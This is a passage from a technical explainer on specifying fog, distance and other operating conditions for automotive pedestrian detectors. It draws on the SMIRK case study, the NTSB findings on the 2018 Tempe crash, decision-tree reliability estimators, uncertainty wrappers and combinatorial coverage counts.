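"Fog" is still too vague to guide data collection. Suppose the detector found the pedestrian in 21 of 25 encounters in light fog and nine of 25 in dense fog, which together make up the 50 foggy encounters in the team's first batch. Its overall rate of 60% would be well below its 84% in light fog and well above its 36% in dense fog. The team might instead specify fog by visibility, the distance at which a dark object disappears from view, and divide the range from 1,000 metres down to 80 metres into three bands. Each band should be narrow enough that the detector performs about equally well throughout it.

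The minimum count depends on what the team wants to claim. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 5% of pedestrians in a band, the team needs 59 test encounters without a miss, because a detector that misses exactly 5% would do that less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048). With one miss, the team needs 93. The first batch had only 50 foggy encounters, so even a perfect score would not have been enough. The encounters must also be separate, since ten frames from one approach show nearly the same scene. No such formula exists for training images, so the team can only add more until the results in that band level off.

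SMIRK's ranges are exact because scripts produced every image. Pedestrians crossed the road at 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres per second, at seven angles, from ten distances and from either side, which makes 560 scenarios. In another 56, they walked or ran along the road. Repeating these 616 scenarios with each of eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue gives 4,928 in total.

Such precise settings make omissions easy to find. One data requirement covers pedestrian paces from standing still up to 15 km/h, but the slowest speed in the scripts is 1 metre per second. According to the published counts, every pedestrian image in both test sets shows someone walking or running, so none shows a pedestrian standing still. As evidence that the data meet the requirement, Borg and colleagues cite the varied shapes of the boxes around the pedestrians, which indicate walking and running but don't show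 whether anyone is standing still. SMIRK braked in all three of the later driving tests with a stationary pedestrian, so the gap may be harmless here, but Borg and colleagues note that some detection systems have difficulty with stationary pedestrians.

The requirement for "different levels of occlusion" has no minimum count. The team tested occlusion on pedestrians at the edge of the picture, who made up 778 (0.6%) of the 135,139 pedestrian images in the developers' test set. The model missed 169 of them (22%), and these were most of its 191 misses. Its miss rate within 50 metres was still 0.28%, far below the 7% limit, because the test set had so few images of pedestrians at the edge.

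Combinations of conditions soon outnumber the tests that anyone can run. SMIRK's driving tests with pedestrians had 2,430 possible combinations, and Borg and colleagues chose 25 scenarios meant to include every pair of values at least once. But six human figures and five crossing angles make 30 pairs, and each scenario can include only one of them, so 25 scenarios cannot cover every pair. Multiplying the numbers of values for the two conditions with the most values gives a lower bound on the scenarios needed.

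### The assumptions that remain

The team should write down whatever the specification leaves out as an assumption. SMIRK's assumptions include a clean camera and upright pedestrians, so the system is not required to recognise someone sitting or lying on the road. That is harmless in a simulator, but people on real roads sometimes fall over. For each assumption, the team should note what ensures it holds and what the car does when it doesn't. For example, if the fictional team assumes at least 80 metres of visibility, the note has to name the part of the car that checks this.

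Tools also introduce assumptions. Borg and colleagues gave every simulated pedestrian the same radar signature and every other object a simple spherical one. They acknowledge that more elaborate signatures might have changed the test results.

### How the SMIRK team checked its data

SMIRK's data requirements fall under four headings: the data must be relevant to the ODD, complete, balanced and accurate. Reviewers from the partner organisations inspected the requirements document. The team read through the scripts that generated the images and wrote automatic tests for simple properties such as image size. Other checks varied with the requirement.

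For the dataset to be complete, its images must represent "all distances to crossing pedestrians from 10 m up to 100 m". The team plotted the distances in the dataset and confirmed that they span this range. The requirement is good because anyone with the data can repeat the check and get the same answer.

One accuracy requirement is that "all bounding boxes produced shall include the entirety of the pedestrian." For this, the team relied on the simulator, which supplies the pedestrian's exact pixels, and checked a sample by hand. Even exact labels can mislead. In one test image, the official box was much larger than the visible part of the pedestrian, probably because of a single stray pixel below the arm. The box met the requirement, but the model's smaller box counted as an error.

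To balance the dataset, the team compared it with Swedish accident statistics. Men make up 57% of the pedestrians killed and women 31%, and the team chose 50% men and 37.5% women to reduce a possible gender bias. These percentages describe the whole dataset, but the model learned from only part of it. The development set contained three adults from the eight human figures. The team kept the other five figures for testing, so that the tests would use unfamiliar ones.

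To prevent ghost braking, SMIRK has an additional model that rejects objects unlike those in the training data. On the verification set, this model raised the number of pedestrian images that SMIRK missed from 4,255 to 7,017. Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 were of the construction worker, who does not appear in the development set. SMIRK still met its performance limits, but a requirement to include "all types of pedestrians" should specify which datasets must include them.

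### Negative examples from a simulator

Another balance requirement reads: "The data set shall contain both positive and negative examples." Borg and colleagues included it mainly to match earlier work and to head off questions from assessors, since everything in a picture outside the pedestrian's box already counts as a negative example. On a real road, those negative examples would include bushes, signposts and shadows, but the simulator shows only what a script puts there, and its background hardly changes apart from drifting clouds. A model can therefore learn very little about what isn't a pedestrian from a dataset that meets the requirement.

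The team had to add pictures of cylinders to the development data before the model could tell pedestrians from simple shapes. The developers then tested the model with spheres and cones, and it mistook some of these for pedestrians. It made 0.42 false detections per 100 images within 80 metres, about four times the limit of 0.1, and cones caused twice as many as spheres. Using the additional model that rejects unfamiliar objects reduced the rate to 0.012. Borg and colleagues conclude that simulated data are particularly weak on negative examples, and they leave open how to write requirements for such examples.

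### Where the conditions come from

Requirements can't cover conditions that nobody thought of, so many teams start from an expert ontology or taxonomy, a catalogue of road types, weather, objects and so on. Borg and colleagues based SMIRK's ODD on a taxonomy from the US road safety agency NHTSA. A catalogue helps people remember whole categories, but it lacks anything its compilers missed and doesn't show which entries affect a particular detector. SMIRK's pedestrians came from the simulator's catalogue rather than from traffic observations and accident statistics, so the data has that catalogue's gaps. All the road workers are men, all the children are boys, and none of the eight figures uses a wheelchair.

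Checklists of known safety concerns, such as those of Willers and colleagues and of Abrecht and colleagues, start from how neural networks fail. They prompt a team to ask whether the data represent the ODD or whether the confidence scores are meaningful, which a list of weather conditions would not do. But a general checklist is unlikely to include a local condition such as fog in one river valley. Reviewers can fill some of the gaps. When the partner organisations inspected SMIRK's system requirements, they found that two were missing, one requiring the model to recognise pedestrians of any size and the other requiring it to recognise pedestrians of any appearance.

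Field experience reveals conditions that nobody would have thought to list without it. However, it provides few examples of rare events, and it helps only if it reaches the people who write the specification.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct how the software had interpreted her. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence to a tenth of a second.

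The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and then alternated between the two. At 2.6 seconds before the impact, it classified her as a bicycle and kept that class for a while. Each time the class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane, and at first neither prediction put her in the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before the impact, it placed her partly in the car's path and planned to steer around her. It did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact, when it was too late to steer around her.

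The NTSB gives three reasons for these wrong predictions. The software never recognised her as a pedestrian, it did not use an object's history after reclassifying the object, and it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The missing goal is a specification insufficiency. The software could in principle predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's movements, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

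The company knew enough to fill this gap. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators said they occasionally met people crossing between crosswalks, and their training prepared them for it. But the company's limits on testing concerned speed, road type, weather and road surface, and someone could review all of these without thinking about where people walk. Accident records would not have revealed the problem either, because they listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries on that stretch in ten years.

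The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, not the missing goal. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact, whereas an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB listed three failures by the company as contributing factors: inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators, and not guarding against their complacency. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

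Other design decisions removed further protection. After recognising an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, and it would not brake hard just to soften a collision it could no longer avoid. The company had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

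The company later changed the software so that it could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road at any point, kept an object's history when its class changed, and no longer suppressed braking. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because several things changed at once, the simulation cannot show how much the missing goal contributed to the crash.

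### Requirements that go out of date

A list can also become wrong after a team finishes it. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, studied how requirements for perception systems become incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated. They call the accumulated problems requirements debt, because someone has to deal with them later at greater cost. Between March and June 2025 they interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers for about an hour each, mainly about work in the Swedish car industry, and sorted more than 800 passages from the transcripts into themes.

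The interviews suggest several ways this debt builds up. Engineers retrain a model or give it a new ability, such as predicting where a pedestrian will go, but the documents still describe the old behaviour. New versions arrive faster than anyone can verify them. A better camera or lidar changes the resolution or range that other requirements depend on. If the team postpones recalibration, the sensor data no longer fit the software that combines them. Countries adapt their safety tests, so each market ends up with its own version of the requirements. Saeeda and Abraham describe a similar lag for qualities such as safety and cybersecurity, where the evidence falls behind changing standards.

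SMIRK requires the format of each image to be representative of what the sensors on the car capture. If a team with such a requirement fits a new camera, all the old images may violate the requirement, including foggy ones that took a winter to collect.

Sixteen interviews can show that practitioners recognise these problems, but not how common or costly they are. The interviewees talked about outdated documents and late tests, and Saeeda and Abraham made the connection to the theory of debt. Teams can still take an easy precaution by noting next to each requirement which events should reopen it, such as a new camera, a retrained model or a new sales region.

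### Human conditions and the model's own domain

Even an up-to-date list describes the world as people see it. In their SAFECOMP position paper *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) object that a neural network responds to arrays of numbers, and that the domain it works in may look quite different from the one people describe. They show a piece of street art that a detector labelled as a bus. They worry that testing organised around conditions as people describe them gives false confidence, and think that a tighter ODD or more data will at best "plug a few more holes".

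One proposal is for engineers to design the model using the human ODD, test the trained model to find where it actually works, and use the gaps between the two in the safety analysis. They would retrain the model only if a gap posed a severe risk and they had no more effective way to address it elsewhere in the system.

Some evidence supports Ryan and McDermid. SMIRK's model mistook cones for pedestrians, and the five detectors that Vassilev and colleagues tested detected a nearby stop sign with lower confidence in clear weather after its colour, contrast and texture were changed. Ryan and McDermid also warn against assuming that fog or rain is hard for a network because it is hard for people, although fog did lower the detectors' confidence in the same tests. The Tempe crash, which they also cite, supports them less well, because a human reviewer could have questioned the missing goal and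 the discarded history in the design.

The human list has practical advantages. People can send out a camera crew, instruct a driver or restrict a route only in terms they understand. The list can also guide data collection before a model exists, whereas engineers can probe a model only after training it, and retraining may change the result. Ryan and McDermid keep the human ODD as the starting point. They report no experiment, call translating a model's internal view into real-world conditions a substantial challenge, and say they are unsure how feasible their approach would be.

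For now, the human list seems the better guide to what to collect first, provided that the team treats its categories as provisional.

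## Recording conditions and results, and fitting a readable model to them

After listing the conditions that might affect its detector, the design team tests which ones do. It runs the detector on labelled images, records the conditions and the result for each pedestrian in a table, and fits a simple model to the table. This model is the reliability estimator, and the team makes most of the decisions that determine how useful it is before fitting it.

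### One row per pedestrian

Each row usually describes one pedestrian in one frame. Some columns hold the condition variables and others hold targets, which describe how well the detector did. Three rows of the fictional team's table might look like this:

| Scene | Distance | Occlusion | Visibility | Found | Overlap | Score | Centre shift | Size shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 38 m | 0% | 10,000 m | Yes | 0.93 | 0.91 | 4% | +6% |
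| 47 | 42 m | 0% | 300 m | No | – | – | – | – |
| 47 | 40 m | 0% | 300 m | Yes | 0.62 | 0.56 | 22% | −15% |

To fill in the targets, the team has to match the detector's boxes with the true ones. The usual measure of overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. To measure box errors for the YOLOv5 detector, *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (2022) matches each person with the predicted box that overlaps most. The team also has to decide how much overlap counts as a correct detection. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, require only 0.25, so a box of the right size still passes if it is off to one side by 60% of its width. That is probably good enough for braking but not for steering around someone.

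The prediction target closest to the safety requirement is whether the detector found the pedestrian. The detector's confidence score requires no labelling, but a model fitted to it predicts only the score, which can be high even when the detector is wrong.

Box shifts matter when the car has to know exactly where the pedestrian is. They can be measured only for pedestrians the detector found, so a table of shifts leaves out the worst failures, which are the missed pedestrians. The boxes may look more accurate in dense fog if the detector finds only the easiest pedestrians there. The fictional table gives the centre shift as a percentage of the box's width, because the same shift is a more serious error for a narrow box. *Monotonic Risk Relationships* instead divides box coordinates by the size of the image, so a sideways shift of 20 pixels in an image 1,280 pixels wide is always 1.6%. That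 shift is a small error if the pedestrian's box is 200 pixels wide, but if the box is only 20 pixels wide, the predicted box misses her completely.

This table has no rows for false detections, because there is no pedestrian to describe. To study ghost braking, the team needs a second table with one row per frame and a target such as the number of boxes that match no pedestrian.

### Simulated or recorded scenes

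In a simulator, the team controls the fog and knows every distance and true bounding box exactly. It can also vary one condition at a time, whereas fog on real roads tends to come with cold mornings and a low sun. Real recordings show how often each condition occurs, but the data that would reveal a strong effect on the model can be sparse in a representative sample and hard to collect, as Michael Kläs notes in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018).

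Gerber and colleagues dealt with this by making two kinds of table in the simulator CARLA. They varied the weather uniformly in the rows used to fit their estimators, so that rare weather appeared as often as common weather. For the rows used to calibrate and evaluate the estimators, they drew the weather at random from ten years of observations.

The second step is necessary because a group's error rate, like the detector's overall success rate, depends on how common each condition is. The uniform rows help the estimator pick out dense fog, and the representative rows correct the group's error rate.

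### Keeping each scene together

A car approaching a pedestrian records dozens of nearly identical frames. If the team split the rows at random between the training and test sets, the test set would be full of near copies of training rows. Weather makes this worse because it hardly changes during one approach. For example, if only scene 47 has a visibility of exactly 300 metres, a flexible model can identify the scene by that number and memorise how the detector performed in it. The model would then score well on the test without having learned how fog affects the detector.

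The team should therefore assign whole scenes to one set or the other, as Gerber and colleagues did when they divided their representative data between calibration and evaluation. The table includes the scene number for this purpose, and the team must not use it as a condition variable.

### How a decision tree divides the table

A decision tree splits the rows into groups by asking yes-or-no questions about the condition variables, such as whether visibility is below 1,000 metres. Suppose the team has 1,000 rows, all showing unoccluded pedestrians in daylight, and the detector found this many:

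| | Clear air | Fog (visibility below 1,000 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 m away | 343 of 350 (98%) | 120 of 150 (80%) |
| 25 to 50 m away | 322 of 350 (92%) | 45 of 150 (30%) |

The tree starts with all 1,000 rows in one group, of which the detector found 83%. To choose a question, the standard algorithm, CART, needs a measure of how mixed a group is. One common choice is the Gini index, which for a group with success rate *p* is

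$$G = 2p(1-p)$$

This is the chance that two rows drawn at random from the group (with replacement) have different results. It is zero if the detector found everyone or no one. For the whole table it is 2 × 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.282.

The algorithm then tries every threshold in every column. For each one, it calculates the Gini index of the two resulting groups and averages them, weighted by their numbers of rows. Splitting at 25 metres lowers the index to 0.264 and splitting by fog lowers it to 0.215, so the algorithm splits by fog first. It then repeats the process within each group. Among the foggy rows, splitting by distance lowers the index a lot, because the success rates on either side of 25 metres are 80% and 30%. Among the clear rows, it lowers the index very little. If the team has set the algorithm to ignore such small gains, the tree stops with three final groups, called leaves: clear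 air, with 5% of pedestrians missed; fog at up to 25 metres, with 20% missed; and fog beyond 25 metres, with 70% missed.

To forecast a new case, one answers the tree's questions and uses the success rate in the leaf they lead to. A group's Gini index is exactly twice the Brier score of forecasting the group's success rate for every row in it, so a tree that lowers the Gini index at each step also lowers the Brier score on the data it was grown from. The Brier score is 0.141 for the undivided table and 0.089 with the three leaves.

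Looking at the columns one at a time would have shown that fog and distance both matter, but not that fog matters mostly beyond 25 metres. Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024), in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, use both approaches on lidar-based and camera-based detectors. They relate each factor separately to pedestrian detection errors, then train a random forest to predict the errors.

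### Forests and boosting

A single tree is sensitive to the sample. If two questions are nearly equally good, changing a few rows can change which one comes first, and then everything below it changes too. A random forest reduces this sensitivity by averaging the predictions of many trees. Each tree learns from its own sample of the rows, drawn with replacement, so some rows appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. Each split can use only a random selection of the columns, so that the trees don't all contain the same questions.

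Analysts often test a tree on the rows left out of its training sample. In driving data, those rows usually come from the same scenes as the training rows, so near copies are again a problem. Sampling whole scenes instead of individual rows avoids this.

Boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors that remain. In the example, a first forecast of 83% for all conditions is 12 percentage points too low in clear air and 28 too high in fog. The next tree is fitted to these corrections, and the model adds a fraction of them, say half, which gives 89% and 69%. Later trees reduce the remaining errors and also account for distance. Boosted trees are often more accurate than a forest, but no single tree can be interpreted on its own. Gerber and colleagues left boosting out of their comparison because the differently weighted trees would be hard to interpret.

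A forest is not easy to read either, because one hundred trees with 30 leaves each contain 3,000 rules. Each rule is simple, but nobody will read them all. In practice, it makes sense to use a single tree for the explanation and a forest to check how much that tree misses.

### Why read the model at all

A neural network could also predict the detector's errors, perhaps better. Several methods don't use the recording conditions at all. *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman) reviews methods for detecting perception errors while the car is driving, when no labels are available. Some use confidence scores, some estimate a performance measure, and others check for disagreement between sensors or algorithms or compare the situation with past experience. *LFA* (2026) describes reading the detector's internal features as a more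 recent and promising direction.

These methods are mainly useful for raising an alarm, after which the car can hand over to the driver or make a safe stop. An engineer can use a readable result such as "fog, more than 25 metres away, 70% missed" to decide what to photograph next, but cannot do this with an alarm based on internal features. A safety assessor can also check the readable result against the written ODD or ask for a test drive in exactly those conditions. Readability is therefore worth some loss of accuracy for diagnosis, but much less for an alarm.

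### Predicting the output of YOLOv5

In *Safety Assessment*, Kurzidem, Misik and colleagues (2022) used condition variables they considered relevant to safety to train random forests on a YOLOv5 detector. The forests predicted three targets: the softmax score (the detector's confidence in the class), the shift of the box's centre and the shift in its size. Their predictions of the score were reliable only within certain limits, and those of the two shifts only when the shifts were small.

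Averaging may partly explain the failure on large shifts. When a tree predicts a number, each leaf forecasts the average target value of its training rows. If a leaf holds 19 rows with a shift of 2% and one with a shift of 40%, it forecasts 3.9% for all of them. Averaging the predictions of a forest's trees pulls rare extremes further towards the middle. Missing condition variables would have the same effect.

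Whatever the cause, a small predicted shift is poor evidence that the real shift is small, and large shifts are the ones a safety analysis most needs to find. A team could instead make the target a yes-or-no question, such as whether the centre is off by more than a quarter of the box's width. Each leaf would then give the frequency of large shifts, which an average can hide. Kurzidem, Burton and Schleiss (2023), in *AI for Safety*, later extended the forest with boosting and several targets at once, in the study that identified fog density as a missing condition variable.

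### An upper limit on the error in each group

The error rate in a leaf is an estimate, and a leaf with few rows may look safe by chance. Kläs and Sembach (2019) introduced the uncertainty wrapper, which replaces this estimate with an upper limit. The wrapper surrounds an existing model without changing it and accounts for three sources of error: the model's general fit, the quality of the current input, and use of the model outside its intended setting.

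Gerber and colleagues illustrate this with a network that reads traffic signs and reports a confidence of 0.9999. In dry weather in Germany, the wrapper estimates that the chance of an error is below 0.3%. In rain, this upper limit rises to 2.1%. If the GPS coordinates are in New York, outside the intended area, the limit is 100% because the wrapper has no evidence about that area.

A decision tree accounts for input quality. After growing it on one set of rows, the analysts pass fresh rows through it, count the errors in each leaf and calculate the highest error rate compatible with that count at a chosen confidence level. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) removes splits until every leaf has at least 200 fresh rows, and uses a confidence level of 99.9%. A leaf with exactly 200 rows and no errors then has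 a limit of 1 − 0.001^(1/200), or 3.4%. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023), which applies the method to a model that identifies cell types, accepts leaves with 50 rows for some types at 99% confidence. An error-free leaf of that size has a limit of 8.8%. Smaller leaves describe conditions more precisely, but at a given confidence level their lowest possible limit is higher.

These limits assume independent samples. Two hundred frames from five approaches do not justify 3.4%, even if they all turned out well.

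The wrapper also needs the values of the condition variables while the car is driving. A rain sensor can supply some of them, but the distance to a pedestrian the detector has missed is usually unknown. The wrapper can still estimate how likely the detector would be to miss a pedestrian at a given distance, such as 40 metres ahead in the current fog, and the car can choose its speed accordingly. For diagnosis after the fact, the labels supply the distance.

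### Softer boundaries

A tree's predictions jump at its thresholds. In an example from slides by Gerber and colleagues, the tree predicts an error probability of 16% for a pedestrian 11.450 metres away and 43% for one a millimetre further away. Both figures can be correct averages for their groups, but the detector's performance almost certainly doesn't change that abruptly.

Gerber and colleagues compared a single tree with five alternatives that smooth such jumps. They ran YOLOv3, an older detector trained on photographs, on CARLA images of pedestrians up to 25 metres away, and recorded distance, occlusion, type of pedestrian, position in the image, sun position, cloud, rain, fog, wind and road wetness. The training table had 1,204,119 rows, the calibration table 402,040 and the evaluation table 400,884. They calibrated at a confidence level of 99.99%.

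Besides the random forest, the alternatives were fuzzy trees, soft trees and ensembles of each. A fuzzy tree lets a row belong partly to several groups. In one example, a pedestrian at 8.76 metres belongs half to the near group and half to the middle group. The forecast is the weighted average of the leaves that her row reaches: 0.5 × 0.38 + 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.27. A soft tree works similarly, with a smooth S-shaped curve at each threshold.

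| Estimator | Brier score | Unspecificity | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 0.1218 | 0.1211 | 0.0007 |
| Random forest | 0.1191 | 0.0065 | 0.1126 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.1357 | 0.0125 | 0.1232 |
| Fuzzy forest | 0.1380 | 0.0041 | 0.1339 |
| Soft tree | 0.1624 | 0.0000 | 0.1624 |
| Ensemble of soft trees | 0.1628 | 0.0000 | 0.1628 |

Forecasting the overall error rate of about 28% for every row would score 0.203, so all six learned something from the conditions. The last two columns add up to the Brier score. Unspecificity is the variation in results among rows with the same forecast, and unreliability is the mismatch between the forecasts and the actual error rates. Gerber and colleagues conclude that softening makes forecasts more specific but much less reliable and more overconfident, and that this makes the forest less attractive despite its slightly better Brier score.

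The calculation itself probably causes much of that contrast. It compares each distinct forecast with the error rate among the rows that received it. If three of ten rows are errors and all ten receive a forecast of 0.3, the unreliability is zero and the unspecificity is 0.21. If the forecasts are instead 0.301, 0.302 and so on, they have barely changed, but each row becomes its own group with an error rate of 0 or 1. The unspecificity then drops to zero and the unreliability rises to about 0.21, most of which counts as overconfidence. Smooth methods give almost every row its own forecast, and their near-zero unspecificity alongside the worst Brier scores in the table fits this explanation. Grouping similar forecasts before the calculation would show how much of the contrast is real.

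The Brier score itself does not have this problem. By that measure, the forest improved on the single tree by less than 0.003, and the fuzzy and soft methods were worse. They are also harder to follow, since a forecast from a fuzzy tree eight levels deep can combine up to 256 leaves. For diagnosis, a single tree seems preferable despite its jumps. A sharp boundary does little harm when an engineer only wants to know which group of conditions to look at, and the upper limit for a leaf comes from a simple count. Smooth changes matter more when a planner sets the car's speed from the forecast.

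### How the fitted model can mislead

Analysts often summarise a forest by ranking its variables. One common method, permutation importance, shuffles one column and measures how much worse the forecasts become. In the autumn batch described earlier, shuffling the fog column would raise the Brier score by 0.127. Suppose the table also has a humidity column that rises and falls exactly with the fog, and half of the trees use each column. Shuffling either column alone now raises the score by only 0.032, because the trees that use the other still work. Fog is as harmful as before, but it looks a quarter as important and may rank below a trivial variable. Shuffling the two columns together raises the score by 0.127 again.

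Rengasamy, Rothwell and Figueredo (2020), in *Towards a More Reliable Interpretation of Machine Learning Outputs for Safety-Critical Systems*, warn that correlated variables can receive arbitrary shares of the importance, and that different ways of measuring importance can disagree. Another common method, adding up how much each variable reduces the Gini index, tends to favour variables with many possible values, such as distance, over yes-or-no variables. Rengasamy and colleagues propose combining several measures and several models, which reduced the error in the estimated importance by 15% overall on artificial data where the true importance was known. Nobody knows the true importance for real driving data, so a ranking is better treated as a list of things to test.

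A readable model can also be too coarse. Suppose 50 of the 700 clear-air rows have a low sun, and the detector missed the pedestrian in 25 of those rows but in only ten of the other 650. The leaf for clear air then has 35 misses in 700 rows, or 5%. If every leaf must have at least 200 rows, the tree can't give the 50 low-sun rows their own leaf, even though the table records the sun's height. An upper limit on the miss rate calculated for the clear-air leaf would be valid for the leaf's average but far too low for pedestrians under a low sun, half of whom the detector missed.

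Simulated data can also contain only the conditions that the simulator supports. The weather columns in the study by Gerber and colleagues are settings that CARLA offers. A dirty lens or spray from a lorry can't show up as a cause of errors if no image contains it. Error rates on real roads may also differ from those in simulation, so before relying on a leaf such as "fog beyond 25 metres", the team should record some real approaches in those conditions and compare the miss rates.

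## Inspecting the data for uncovered conditions and unclear labels

A reliability estimator can reveal the effect of fog only if its table has enough foggy rows and those rows are labeled correctly. The fictional team can check both without changing the detector, and can do most of the checks without running it.

### Counting combinations

Suppose the team has 10,000 labelled frames, each showing one pedestrian, and now records the weather as well. The frames fall into these groups:

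| Condition | Share of frames |
|---|---|
| Weather | Clear 60%, overcast 25%, rain 12%, fog 2%, snow 1% |
| Time of day | Day 70%, night 15%, dusk 10%, dawn 5% |
| Distance | 25% in each of four bands |
| Occlusion | None 70%, partial 20%, heavy 10% |

A dataset with 200 foggy frames can still contain very few examples of each foggy condition. Five types of weather, four times of day, four distance bands and three levels of occlusion make 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 240 combinations, or cells, and 48 of these involve fog. The foggy frames therefore average only about four per cell.

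The 240 cells average 42 frames each, but the counts vary widely. If the conditions occur independently, the team can expect 735 frames of unoccluded pedestrians in clear daylight in each distance band, and 0.25 frames of heavily occluded pedestrians in fog at dawn. About 35 cells would be empty, nearly all of them in fog or snow. But fog is more common at dawn than in the afternoon, so the team should count the frames in each cell instead of multiplying the shares.

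The result also depends on how the team defines the cells. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) notes that continuous values such as distance must be divided into a finite set of ranges before anyone can count combinations. Wider bands make coverage look better. If the team splits fog into three bands of visibility, the number of cells rises from 240 to 336 and more of them are empty, even though the images are the same.

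### Pairwise coverage

Filling every cell soon becomes impossible, since ten conditions with four values each make more than a million cells. Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues faced this problem at Bosch with a test set for pedestrian detection, which had to vary clothing, body size, time of day, type of intersection, background and weather. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, they used combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering that covers combinations of a few conditions at a time instead of combinations of all of them, to design test sets and identify which data to collect next.

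The most common version is pairwise coverage, the target of SMIRK's 25 driving scenarios, in which any two values of different conditions have to appear together at least once. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) gives the general measure for groups of *t* conditions:

$$CC^t(D)=\frac{|D^t|}{|\mathcal{U}^t|}$$

Here $D^t$ is the set of *t*-way combinations that appear in the dataset, and $\mathcal{U}^t$ is the set of all valid ones, meaning those that can occur. Pairwise coverage is the case *t* = 2. The team's four conditions make 95 pairs of values, such as fog and night. Each frame covers six of these pairs, so 20 well-chosen frames, one for each pair of weather and time of day, are enough to cover all 95.

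Those 20 frames leave at least 220 of the 240 cells empty. Suppose the detector fails only when fog, darkness and heavy occlusion occur together. A pairwise set must include fog at night, heavy occlusion in fog and heavy occlusion at night, but these can be three different frames, none of which triggers the failure. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 80 frames.

*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs found more than 90% of software failures. This result may not hold for neural networks. In ordinary software, a particular combination often sends the program down a faulty branch, and one test exposes the fault. A detector may find only seven of ten pedestrians under the same combination of conditions, so one success is weak evidence that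 it handles the combination reliably.

The pass rate on a pairwise set also isn't an estimate of the pass rate on the road. Fog makes up about a fifth of the 20 frames but only 2% of the original data. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) shows, in an experiment with an object detector and the COCO photographs, the errors that can arise when testers calculate pass rates from combinatorial selections. Pairwise coverage is best treated as a low-effort way to find gaps in the data.

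*Systematic Training and Testing* describes a related measure, the proportion of combinations in one dataset that are absent from another. If recordings from test cars contain 90 of the 95 pairs and the training data lack nine of those 90, the proportion is 10%. The list of the nine missing pairs is more useful than the percentage, because the camera crew can use it to decide what to photograph.

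### How many cases are enough

A cell with one frame is no longer empty, but it supports almost no claim about the detector. The calculation that gave 59 test encounters for a 5% miss rate works for any number of cases. If the detector succeeds in all *n* independent cases, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ has fallen to 5%:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

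To support a claim that the detector fails in less than 1% of cases, the team therefore needs about 300 cases without a failure. The average cell has 42 frames, so even a perfect score supports only a bound of about 7%. Each failure raises the number of cases needed, because the bound is about 4.7/*n* after one failure and 6.3/*n* after two.

Testing 300 cases in each of the 240 cells would take 72,000 cases. With 300 cases for each pair of values, the team would need 6,000, but it could then make the 1% claim only about pairs such as fog at night, averaged over the distances and levels of occlusion in the test. Even if the team tested all 240 cells, some would probably show no failures by chance. If the detector's true failure rate were exactly 1% in every cell, about 12 of the 240 would still show no failures in 300 cases.

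### Why video frames count for less

At ten frames per second, 10,000 frames are less than 17 minutes of video, and nearly identical frames from a single approach add little new evidence.

Statisticians who sample in clusters use an approximate correction. With *m* frames from each scene and a correlation ρ between the results of frames in the same scene, the effective number of cases is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

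Suppose the team has 300 frames without a failure, 30 from each of ten approaches, and ρ is 0.8. The frames then count as about 12 independent cases, and the upper bound on the failure rate is around 22% instead of 1%. The team can't estimate ρ from these frames, because the results don't vary when there are no failures. The cautious choice is to count each approach as one case, which gives a bound of 26%.

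It also makes sense to treat each approach to a pedestrian as one case and check whether the detector found the pedestrian in time for the car to stop. This is closer to the safety requirement than the result for a single frame. But ten approaches on one foggy morning share the same fog, the same light and perhaps the same smear on the lens, so a claim about fog in general needs data from several foggy days. The team should record the number of frames, scenes and days in each cell.

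### Thinly populated regions

Many datasets don't record the weather, so nobody can fill in the cells. An alternative is to use the network's features, the lists of numbers it computes from each image before its output. Images with similar features lie close together in feature space, and an image with few neighbours may belong to a condition that the data barely cover.

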